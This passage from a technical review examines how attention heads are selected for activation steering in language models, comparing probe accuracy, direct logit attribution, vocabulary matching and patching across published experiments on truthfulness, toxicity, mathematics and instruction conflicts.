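This is better evidence for the score than the comparison with ITI, because the layer and the number of heads are the same. But the effect is modest, since steering the selected heads raised accuracy by only 4.2 points over no steering, or 21 of the 500 problems. A paired test would find this gain significant at the 5% level only if steering changed the outcome on fewer than about 115 problems. The baseline here was 40.8%, but the same unsteered model scored 42.4% on this test in the main results. Against that score, the gain is under three points.

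Keeping $\alpha$ the same does not equalise the total size of the intervention either. A head scores highly when $W_O\sigma\theta$ is long and points in the right direction, so the selected heads probably added more to the residual stream than the random ones. When Dutta and colleagues compared groups of layers, they controlled for this by fixing the combined length of the added vectors. Doing the same for the random heads would separate the benefit of a better direction from that of a larger intervention.

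The effects were larger on GSM8K. In that experiment, steering eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy from 65.0% to 83.7%, and steering only the best head raised it to 75.1%. Reversing the direction cut accuracy to 46.8%. Steering these heads therefore affects the model's behavior, although the random-head control covers only MATH-500.

### What a direct-path score leaves out

Dutta and colleagues define a causal head as one where an intervention changes the model's answer. But their score estimates this effect without intervening, and it leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. They acknowledge that scores can't be compared between heads at different depths, so they select heads only from late layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, selecting from the last layer alone worked best on the development problems. That layer has 32 of the model's 1,024 heads.

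The score should be fairly accurate for heads in the last layer, because only that layer's MLP and the final rescaling come between them and the logits. It is much less informative about earlier layers. The combined score of each layer was close to zero for about the first two thirds of the network, which Dutta and colleagues interpret as meaning that those heads contribute little to the output. But an important head that works through later layers, like the lying heads that Campbell and colleagues found, would also have a low score. Dutta and colleagues tested only groups of late layers on their development problems, so the experiment does not show that earlier heads would have been worse.

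The score also targets only the first token. In the paper's data, correct answers often began with "To" and incorrect ones with "$". A steered model typically began "To find the total milk collected" and then worked through the problem briefly. On GSM8K, Llama's average answer grew from 93 to 143 tokens. COMPASS may therefore succeed mainly by making the model show its working despite the instruction to answer directly. Llama scored 83.7% with COMPASS, about the same as the 83.4% it scored when prompted to reason step by step. A useful control would start every answer with "To" without steering any heads. If that worked as well, the selected heads would matter because they can produce a particular opening word, which is a much narrower role than carrying information about correctness.

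### Detecting a property and writing its words

Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, also choose heads by their connection to the vocabulary, but their method looks at what a head normally writes. The method, LocUS, starts with about 140 words that distinguish text with a property, such as toxicity, from text without it. Each word's tokens have directions in the residual stream that raise their logits. LocUS then measures how well a small set of these directions can reconstruct a head's contributions:

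$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - U C \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The columns of $Y$ are the head's contributions on a set of example texts, $U$ contains the word directions, and $C$ holds the amount of each direction used in the reconstruction. The reconstruction can use at most 50 directions, which must be the same for every text. If $e$ is 0.11, the chosen directions account for 11% of the squared size of the head's contributions. LocUS selects heads whose $e$ is more than two standard deviations above the average, which was between 32 and 49 heads in models with about 1,000.

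The full method also restricts each head's steering vector to word-related directions. The table compares ITI with a version that omits this restriction, because that comparison is a closer test of head selection. Both steered the same number of heads. The aim was to reduce toxicity, positive sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so negative changes are improvements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here the openings of Wikipedia articles.

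| Property | Model | Change, ITI heads (%) | Change, LocUS heads (%) | Perplexity: unsteered / ITI / LocUS heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Mistral-7B | −57 | −99 | 7.2 / 8.1 / 13.0 |
| Toxicity | DeepSeek-7B | +38 | −85 | 10.7 / 11.0 / 12.8 |
| Toxicity | Llama-8B | +10 | −88 | 9.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 |
| Positive sentiment | Mistral-7B | −30 | −98 | 6.8 / 6.8 / 11.2 |
| Positive sentiment | DeepSeek-7B | −69 | −98 | 8.3 / 8.5 / 12.9 |
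| Positive sentiment | Llama-8B | −73 | −90 | 8.5 / 8.8 / 16.1 |
| Sycophancy | Mistral-7B | −12 | −11 | 7.2 / 7.6 / 8.3 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek-7B | −34 | −45 | 10.7 / 11.4 / 12.7 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-8B | +1 | +2 | 9.4 / 9.8 / 11.0 |

ITI made sentiment less positive in all three models, so heads with high probe accuracy can work well for steering. But it raised toxicity in two of the three. Tallini and colleagues attribute the difference to what is measured: probe accuracy reflects how well a head detects a property, while their own score reflects how strongly the head writes it. Many heads across many layers had high probe accuracy, but only a few scored high for writing the property's words.

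One possible explanation for the rise in toxicity is that some heads detect toxic content in a prompt, and later layers use that signal to produce a more careful reply. Pushing such a head towards "not toxic" could remove that signal and make the reply more toxic. Tallini and colleagues did not test this, and the push may have disrupted the models in some other way.

LocUS heads did better than ITI heads on toxicity and sentiment in every model, but also increased perplexity more in all nine cases. On Llama-8B, steering sentiment raised perplexity from 8.5 to 16.1 with LocUS heads and to 8.8 with ITI heads. The full method cut sycophancy in DeepSeek-7B by 74%, but raised perplexity from 10.7 to 20.4. Part of LocUS's advantage may therefore come from steering the model more strongly.

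The rule for choosing the steering strength may have favoured LocUS. It allowed perplexity to double on the validation data but allowed accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, to fall by only 1%. Tallini and colleagues found that LocUS tends to reduce fluency and preserve MMLU accuracy, so this rule lets it use high strengths. ITI did lower MMLU accuracy on some tasks. With sentiment steering, Llama-8B's score fell from 0.649 to 0.614 under ITI but was 0.652 with LocUS heads. Comparing the best result at each level of perplexity and MMLU accuracy would show how each method performs at more than one strength.

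The final measurements also suit a score based on words, because classifiers judged toxicity and sentiment, which both show up in word choice. For sycophancy, which depends less on particular words, the two ways of choosing heads gave similar results in two of three models. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to properties that involve some difference in vocabulary.

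### Direct and gradient-based scores

COMPASS and LocUS ignore later layers, so they might miss heads that a fuller estimate would find. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of estimate in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*. They used prompts in which the user's instructions conflict with the system message, for example by asking for an answer in a different language. The system message should take priority.

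Their method, V-Steer, selects heads separately for each prompt. It takes the token that the model is about to produce and uses direct logit attribution to calculate how much each head raises that token's logit by reading the system instruction, $\phi_{\text{system}}$, and by reading the user's instruction, $\phi_{\text{user}}$. V-Steer then edits heads for which

$$\phi_{\text{user}} > \phi_{\text{system}} + \epsilon$$

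where $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. The edit does not add a concept direction. It multiplies the vectors that the head reads from the system instruction by 3.5 and those it reads from the user's instruction by 0.25.

The gradient-based alternative replaces the direct path with the full gradient of the token's log-probability, so it includes effects that pass through later layers. The table gives averages over four kinds of prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows the share of outputs that degenerated into repetition.

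| Heads edited | Follows system instruction (%) | Repetition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | – |
| Chosen by direct attribution | 82.0 | 0.02 |
| Chosen by gradient | 82.4 | 0.02 |
| Random half | 61.6 | 0.35 |
| Those that direct attribution left out | 9.8 | 0.38 |
| All | 83.0 | 0.29 |

The direct and gradient-based scores gave almost the same results, so ignoring later layers made little difference on this task. Zeng and colleagues infer that the two scores select essentially the same heads, but different sets of heads could produce similar accuracy. Counting the heads that both scores select would be a better test. Gema and colleagues found much less overlap between direct attribution and patching on long texts, so the agreement may depend on the task.

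Steering all the heads worked slightly better than steering only the selected ones, so the main benefit of selection was avoiding side effects. Repetition was rare in every condition, but it was 14 times as common when the researchers edited every head.

The number of heads also varied between conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share the vectors that V-Steer edits, and the method edits the whole group if it selects any one of them. If it picked half the heads at random, about 94% of the groups would contain at least one selected head. The set chosen by direct attribution could therefore be much larger than the set it left out, which would partly explain why editing the remaining heads did so little. Zeng and colleagues did not test heads chosen by probe accuracy, so their results support direct attribution over random selection but not over probing.

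### Concepts that are hard to steer anywhere

We learn little from comparing head sets if none of them can produce the desired change. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* when working with ChainSearch, a number puzzle in which the solver combines some or all of six given numbers to reach a target. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch to write out its search, including where it abandons an attempt and backtracks. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

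They then steered different numbers of the model's 22 attention heads, using the probe's weights, the difference of means, or a vector trained directly to make correct answers more likely. The unsteered model gets about 71% of problems right, so roughly 74 of the 256 answers could be corrected. In the main tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5. The difference of means corrected 5 but made 4 correct answers wrong, and the trained vector corrected 5 and made 3 wrong. Steering all 22 heads along their probe weights corrected 3 and made 7 wrong.

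On 512 problems, choosing heads by the separation between their average outputs for correct and incorrect solutions did not consistently beat choosing them at random. This is evidence that good separation is not enough for steering. It is weaker evidence about which heads to choose, because even the trained vectors did not reliably help. Nwadike and colleagues may have found a property that no constant vector can control in this model. With only 22 heads, random sets would also overlap heavily with the selected ones. Two sets of eight, for example, would share about three heads on average.

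Probe accuracy may also predict good steering for some concepts but not others. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) tested this on layers, rather than heads, of Llama-2 and Mistral models. They steered between 8 and 32 layers, chosen by probe accuracy, and tried 31 strengths for each. They measured success by both the change in the concept and the loss of fluency. Higher detection accuracy clearly went with better steering only for truthfulness. For humour, creativity and the quality of answers, some settings worked, but no single setting worked for every concept or model.

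This agrees with the TruthfulQA results from Yin and colleagues, where heads selected by probe accuracy worked better than randomly selected heads in all three models. Toxicity rose under ITI, which suggests that this success may not carry over to other concepts. However, probe-selected heads also helped on MQuAKE, which tests reasoning from a changed fact, so the success is not limited to truthfulness.

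*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* proposes a method that adjusts answer probabilities directly, so its experiment does not compare sets of heads, though it uses ITI as a baseline on multiple-choice questions. It reports that ITI was less accurate than ordinary prompting with examples on MMLU and CommonsenseQA in all three models. On RACE, a reading test, the two were level.

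The ITI figures also look unreliable. In all three models, ITI's accuracy is the same percentage of the accuracy from prompting with examples: 96.2% on MMLU, 91.6% on HellaSwag (sentence completion) and 61.4% on Math-MC (mathematics). Separate experiments on different models would be very unlikely to produce such similar ratios on three tests. Until someone repeats these baselines, they should not count as evidence for or against probe accuracy.

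### Comparing the evidence

The table covers the experiments that steer different sets of heads. "Probe" means the heads with the highest probe accuracy.

| Study | Models and task | Rules compared | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Three models; TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR | Probe, learned scaling, random | Number of heads, trained offsets | 71.9%, 73.4%, 69.4% |
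| Dutta and colleagues, main test | Three models; three mathematics tests | Probe, direct score for the edit | Number of heads, difference of means | Direct score better in nine of nine cases |
| Dutta and colleagues, control | Llama-3.1-8B; MATH-500 | Direct score, random | Number of heads, layers, $\alpha$, difference of means | 45.0%, 41.1% |
| Tallini and colleagues | Three models; toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy | Probe, match to the property's words | Number of heads | Word match better in seven of nine cases, with higher perplexity in all nine |
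| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; conflicting instructions | Direct attribution, gradient, random half | Type and strength of edit | 82.0%, 82.4%, 61.6% |
| Nwadike and colleagues | 3-million-parameter model; ChainSearch | Class separation, random | Number of heads, difference of means | No consistent difference |

Rules based on the model's output beat probe accuracy by large margins when the score used to choose heads is close to the final measurement. COMPASS selects heads that change the first word of an answer, on problems where that word can decide whether the model works through its answer. LocUS selects heads that write a property's words, and classifiers that respond to words then score the result. The heads that Sparse Activation Control selects by path patching likewise had their clearest advantage on tests that counted refusal phrases. By contrast, when Yin and colleagues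 trained the offsets, choosing heads by learned scaling instead of probe accuracy gained only 1.5 points on average.

The advantage is still real, since someone who wants a model to refuse certain requests should choose heads that affect refusals. But a rule that works because it predicts the first token may do worse on behaviour that only appears over a whole answer, such as correcting a false premise.

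Selecting heads by probe accuracy beat random selection in six of Yin and colleagues' nine cases, which is some evidence that probe accuracy indicates where steering works. Head-to-head tests in *REAL* showed that a better classifier can also improve the selection. But the gains may come partly from which layers the selected heads are in. Yin and colleagues tried random selections that either took equal numbers of heads from each layer or favoured important layers, and both did worse than uniform sampling. This suggests that layers don't fully explain the gains, although neither scheme matched how the probe-selected heads were distributed across layers.

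None of these experiments compares heads chosen by probe accuracy with heads chosen by estimated effect while keeping the layers and the total push the same. COMPASS would make this easy to test because it already stores the output of every head. A researcher could rank the heads in Llama-3.1-8B's last layer by probe accuracy, steer the top eight, and compare them with COMPASS's eight and with many random sets of eight. The strengths tested should start near zero, in case one set works best with a small push. Repeating the test in a middle layer, with real patching in place of the direct-path score, would show whether the result holds for heads that act through the rest of the network.

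## What a successful steering result shows about a head

Li and colleagues made a model more truthful by steering the heads with the highest probe accuracy. This indicates that those heads are useful places to edit, but it doesn't establish that the unedited model relied on them, or that the probe found the direction along which the model represents truth. A probe's accuracy can be used to rank heads and its weights can be used as a steering direction, but either can be useful when the other is not. Inference-time intervention (ITI), the method Li and colleagues used, normally takes only the accuracy from the probe and steers along the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers.

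### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Suppose that a head's outputs on true and false examples form Gaussian clouds with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that both classes are equally common. The log-odds that an output $a$ comes from a true example are then

$$-\tfrac12 (a-\mu_+)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_+) + \tfrac12 (a-\mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu_-) = (\mu_+-\mu_-)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a + \text{constant}$$

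The quadratic terms cancel because $\Sigma$ is the same for both classes. The best probe weights are therefore $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta = \mu_+-\mu_-$ is the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this direction given unlimited data. The directions of $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ and $\Delta$ agree if the noise is equally strong in every direction, but usually differ otherwise.

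Take a head that outputs only two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, with

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.3 \\ -4.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The probe's weights point 42 degrees away from the difference of means. The average of $a_2$ is the same for true and false examples, so $a_2$ can't separate them by itself. But its noise is correlated with the noise in $a_1$, and subtracting $0.9\,a_2$ from $a_1$ cancels most of it. This raises accuracy from 69%, using $a_1$ alone, to 87%. Steering along the same weights would raise $a_1$ and lower $a_2$ by nearly as much, even though the average of $a_2$ doesn't differ between true and false examples.

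The effect of such an edit depends on how later layers use the two numbers. The table shows how much a push of length one changes the output in three hypothetical models. In all three, the output is 1 higher on average for true examples than for false ones.

| Output of the model | Push along the difference of means | Push along the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| $a_1 + 2a_2$ | 1.00 | −0.59 |
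| $a_1 - 0.9a_2$ | 1.00 | 1.35 |

In the model that computes $a_1 + 2a_2$, steering towards "true" along the direction of an 87% accurate probe makes the output more like the output for a false statement. In the model that computes $a_1 - 0.9a_2$, the probe's weights are the better direction, because the model cancels the noise in the same way as the probe. The probe is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the head's outputs and the labels.

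The difference of means has the same effect in every row because, if the output is a linear function of the head's values, adding $\Delta$ changes the output by exactly the average gap between true and false examples, which is also the average patching effect. Real models are not linear, so this holds only approximately and for small steps. Even so, the difference of means is more closely connected than the probe's weights to what the head normally does, which may help explain why it outperformed them in ITI's comparison.

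### Similar accuracy, different effects

Marks and Tegmark tested several directions in LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China". They first patched the residual stream to find the token positions and layers that affected whether the model labeled a statement true or false. They then trained probes on activations from the ends of statements and steered at those positions by editing the residual stream rather than single heads.

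The test statements gave English meanings for Spanish words, a topic absent from the probes' training data. After two labelled examples, the model had to continue a new statement with "TRUE" or "FALSE". Marks and Tegmark added each direction to the activations for false statements and measured how much this shifted the model's answer towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident as it was about true statements.

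| Statements used to find the direction | 13B model, logistic regression | 13B model, difference of means | 70B model, logistic regression | 70B model, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
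| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, so accuracy could not have predicted the large differences in the 13B model. The differences were much smaller in the 70B model. When Marks and Tegmark steered true statements towards "FALSE" there, the directions from the four sets of true and false statements scored between 0.89 and 1.03, and neither method had a consistent advantage.

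Differences in vector length may explain part of the gap in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. For logistic regression, this vector is the projection of $\Delta$ onto the probe's weights, which is never longer than $\Delta$. If the angle between $\Delta$ and the weights were 80 degrees, the projection would be 17% as long as $\Delta$. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the gap comes from direction alone.

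Successful steering does not prove that a direction represents truth. The direction in the last row of the table came from text that had nothing to do with truth and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. Probes trained on that text classified true and false statements poorly, and on some datasets did worse than chance. Yet steering with the difference of means from the same text moved the 13B model most of the way to "TRUE". Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so making a statement seem likely may have been enough to move the model.

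There is also reason to expect models to use some kind of truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later tokens. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models. Their explanation makes it less likely that models encode truth without using it, but it doesn't identify which heads use it.

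### Adding a direction and removing it

Steering a head adds $\alpha\,\sigma\,W_O\theta$ to the residual stream. Later layers receive only the sum of all contributions, so the result would be the same if a different head, or a constant bias, had added that vector. A successful edit therefore shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not that the head normally supplies enough of it to matter. The choice of head only restricts the added vector to a subspace, which in LLaMA-7B has 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

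The strength of the steering matters for the same reason. At the best head in LLaMA-7B, the averages for true and false examples are about 1.9 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. ITI's usual strength of 15 shifts the head's output by 15 standard deviations, roughly eight times this distance. A head with a negligible effect on ordinary text could change the answer when its output is shifted that far. Marks and Tegmark's edits moved activations only by the distance between the true and false averages, so they are better evidence about ordinary processing.

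In a removal experiment, the experimenter instead deletes the activation's component along a direction $\theta$ and checks whether the behaviour weakens, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. A badly chosen direction is a much bigger problem for removal than for steering. If $\theta$ lies 60 degrees from the direction that the model uses, doubling the steering strength gives the full intended push. But removing $\theta$ deletes only a quarter of the component that matters ($\cos^2 60° = 0.25$), provided that the activation's components along the model's direction and along the rest of $\theta$ vary independently.

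In 2026, an independent researcher compared the two tests for refusals and sycophancy, using directions in the residual stream. Steering changed the behaviour steadily with strength in every case, but removal often failed:

| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the logistic regression direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Works | Works |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour changes by 3 points the wrong way | Works |
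| Llama-3, sycophancy | Works | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Fails | Fails at three of four training checkpoints |

Neither way of finding a direction was reliably better, so Marks and Tegmark's preference for the difference of means doesn't always hold. The failure in Gemma-2 may come from a feature, such as formality or length, that differs between the two classes. After the researcher removed the largest source of variation within each class and recalculated the difference of means, deleting the new direction changed the refusal rate by 17 points in the way expected.

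This is a small test, and a failed removal does not prove that the model does not use a direction, because later layers may rebuild the missing information. In Mistral-7B, the difference of means had an AUC of 0.49, which is about chance, so its failure does not show that the model leaves readable information unused. The other failures are more informative because those directions could both detect and steer the behaviour.

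### Dormant pathways

An edit can also work through a route that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The value of $h_1$ has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ is always zero. Only $h_3$ carries the signal. Now take a run with $x = 1$ and patch it from a run with $x = 5$, but only along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. This replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged:

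$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \langle v,\, h' - h\rangle\, v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad y = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The network behaves exactly as if its input were 5, even though $v$ does not include $h_3$. The patch takes the difference in $h_1$, which normally has no effect, and uses it to set $h_2$, which normally never changes. Makelov and colleagues call the route through $h_2$ a dormant pathway.

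They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model has to answer "Mary", and some of its heads use the positions of the names to do so. The researchers trained one direction in the hidden activations of an MLP and another in the residual stream, so that patching along either would change this position information. An earlier analysis had found that the MLP contributed little to the task.

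| What the patch replaces | Reduction in preference for the right name (%) | Answers switched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

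In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, but in the residual stream, removing the corresponding part made little difference. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion because in the toy network even $h_3$, the direction that carries the signal, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. In the example above, the output then rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. That figure assumes the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output reaches 5 for both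 $h_3$ and $v$. The test doesn't separate the two directions in the toy network with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it can't show which direction is genuine.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP direction switched only about 4% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a single one can matter without switching it. This is reasonable, but it means the result shows a partial effect rather than control over the model's answer.

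Wu and colleagues then trained a separate direction for each head in the layer where the position information mainly emerges, but none of these directions switched any answers. Editing the two most important heads together switched less than 20% of answers, compared with about 48% for editing the layer's combined attention output. An unsuccessful edit to one head is therefore weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

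The dormant-pathway result may carry over to heads only in part. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so many input directions must have no effect on its output. A head's output projection expands 64 numbers to 768 and normally loses no information, although the result may still have no effect on later layers. But steering can work without a disconnected part, since an experimenter could add 2 to $h_2$ directly and get the same output of 5.

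The difference of means offers some protection, because it has no component along a value that never changes. Trained vectors lack this protection, because training rewards any change that improves the answer. This may be one reason the trained offsets of Yin and colleagues worked fairly well even at random heads.

### When patching doesn't predict where edits work

If an edit can work through routes that the model doesn't normally use, locating a behaviour may not reveal the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They located each fact using a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of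 one MLP layer to make the model give a particular false answer.

At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, the correlation between the patching effect and edit success was −0.13. Across nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%. But edits succeeded almost completely in every tested layer except the last, so little variation was left for patching to explain.

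Other experiments partly answer this objection. Hase and colleagues tested four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Patching results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone. The gain was only about 3 points even when the goal was to recover the right answer from a noisy prompt, which closely matched the patching experiment.

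Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information built up in other layers. More specifically, Makelov and colleagues show that this type of weight edit is often close to an intervention along a single direction, so it can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

These were weight edits to MLPs, but the result also counts against assuming that patching finds the best heads to steer. The concern is greatest for edits that are trained for each site. The effect of a small step along the difference of means is close to the head's average patching effect, so patching should predict weak steering of this kind better than strong steering or trained edits. In COMPASS's random-head control, heads with high estimated effects gained about four points over others in the same layers. This fits the expectation, but the control used only one steering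 strength.

### Judgements and answer letters

Even when a head is a good place to steer, the edit may not control the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested this on NormBank, a dataset about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The researchers found steering directions using prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed what the letters meant without changing the edit.

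Suppose C now means "normal" and A means "expected". Steering from "taboo" to "expected" should favour A if it changes the judgement, but should still favour C if it only promotes a letter. The researchers ran this test on an ITI-style method that chose heads by probe accuracy and steered along the difference of means. The table shows, for three models, the average change in the target answer's log-probability relative to the starting answer's, after subtracting the effect of random directions.

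| Meanings of A, B and C | Change towards the intended label | Change towards the original letter |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | −2.19 | 6.26 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | −3.05 | 6.28 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 0.14 | 6.27 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 1.71 | 7.34 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | −0.56 | 6.35 |

The steering mostly affected the letters. Each letter stands for each label equally often across the six arrangements, so an edit that affected only letters would average zero in the column for labels. The actual average is 0.60, compared with 6.67 for the letters.

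Probe accuracy could not have revealed this problem. The researchers probed heads at the last token of the prompt, after the options. Each label always went with the same letter in the original prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting either the judgement or the letter the model was about to produce.

Experiments on the residual stream support this explanation. Directions from the end of the prompt had an effect of 0.218 on the letters, on a probability scale, while directions from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had an effect of 0.004. The effects on the labels were small for both, at 0.017 and 0.007, so using the earlier position did not recover control over the judgement. For directions from the end of the prompt, a component with 15.4% of the squared length kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The researchers built this component from directions to which the letters'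 logits were most sensitive.

Whether steering follows the answer letters or the labels depends on the model and the task. With residual-stream steering on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, three models followed the letters and Qwen2.5-7B followed the labels. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, acceptable or good, the average over four models favoured the labels in all five new arrangements. A gain under the original letters could therefore reflect either one, and distinguishing them requires changing the answer format.

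Llama-3.1-8B is missing from the ITI averages because steering did not help it even with the original letters, although its best head had a probe accuracy of 78.5%. For this model, steering accurate heads failed across ITI's usual range of settings, but the least harmful setting was also the weakest, with eight heads and a strength of 5, so a gentler edit might have worked.

Whether steering appears to succeed can also depend on whether the model chooses an answer letter or writes freely. The researchers applied published residual-stream directions to two Llama-2 chat models and compared multiple-choice scores with judgements of freely written answers. Steering towards refusal greatly increased the multiple-choice score but did not clearly increase written refusals. Steering towards sycophancy lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48, while the sycophancy of the written answers rose by 1.11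 on a scale from 0 to 10.
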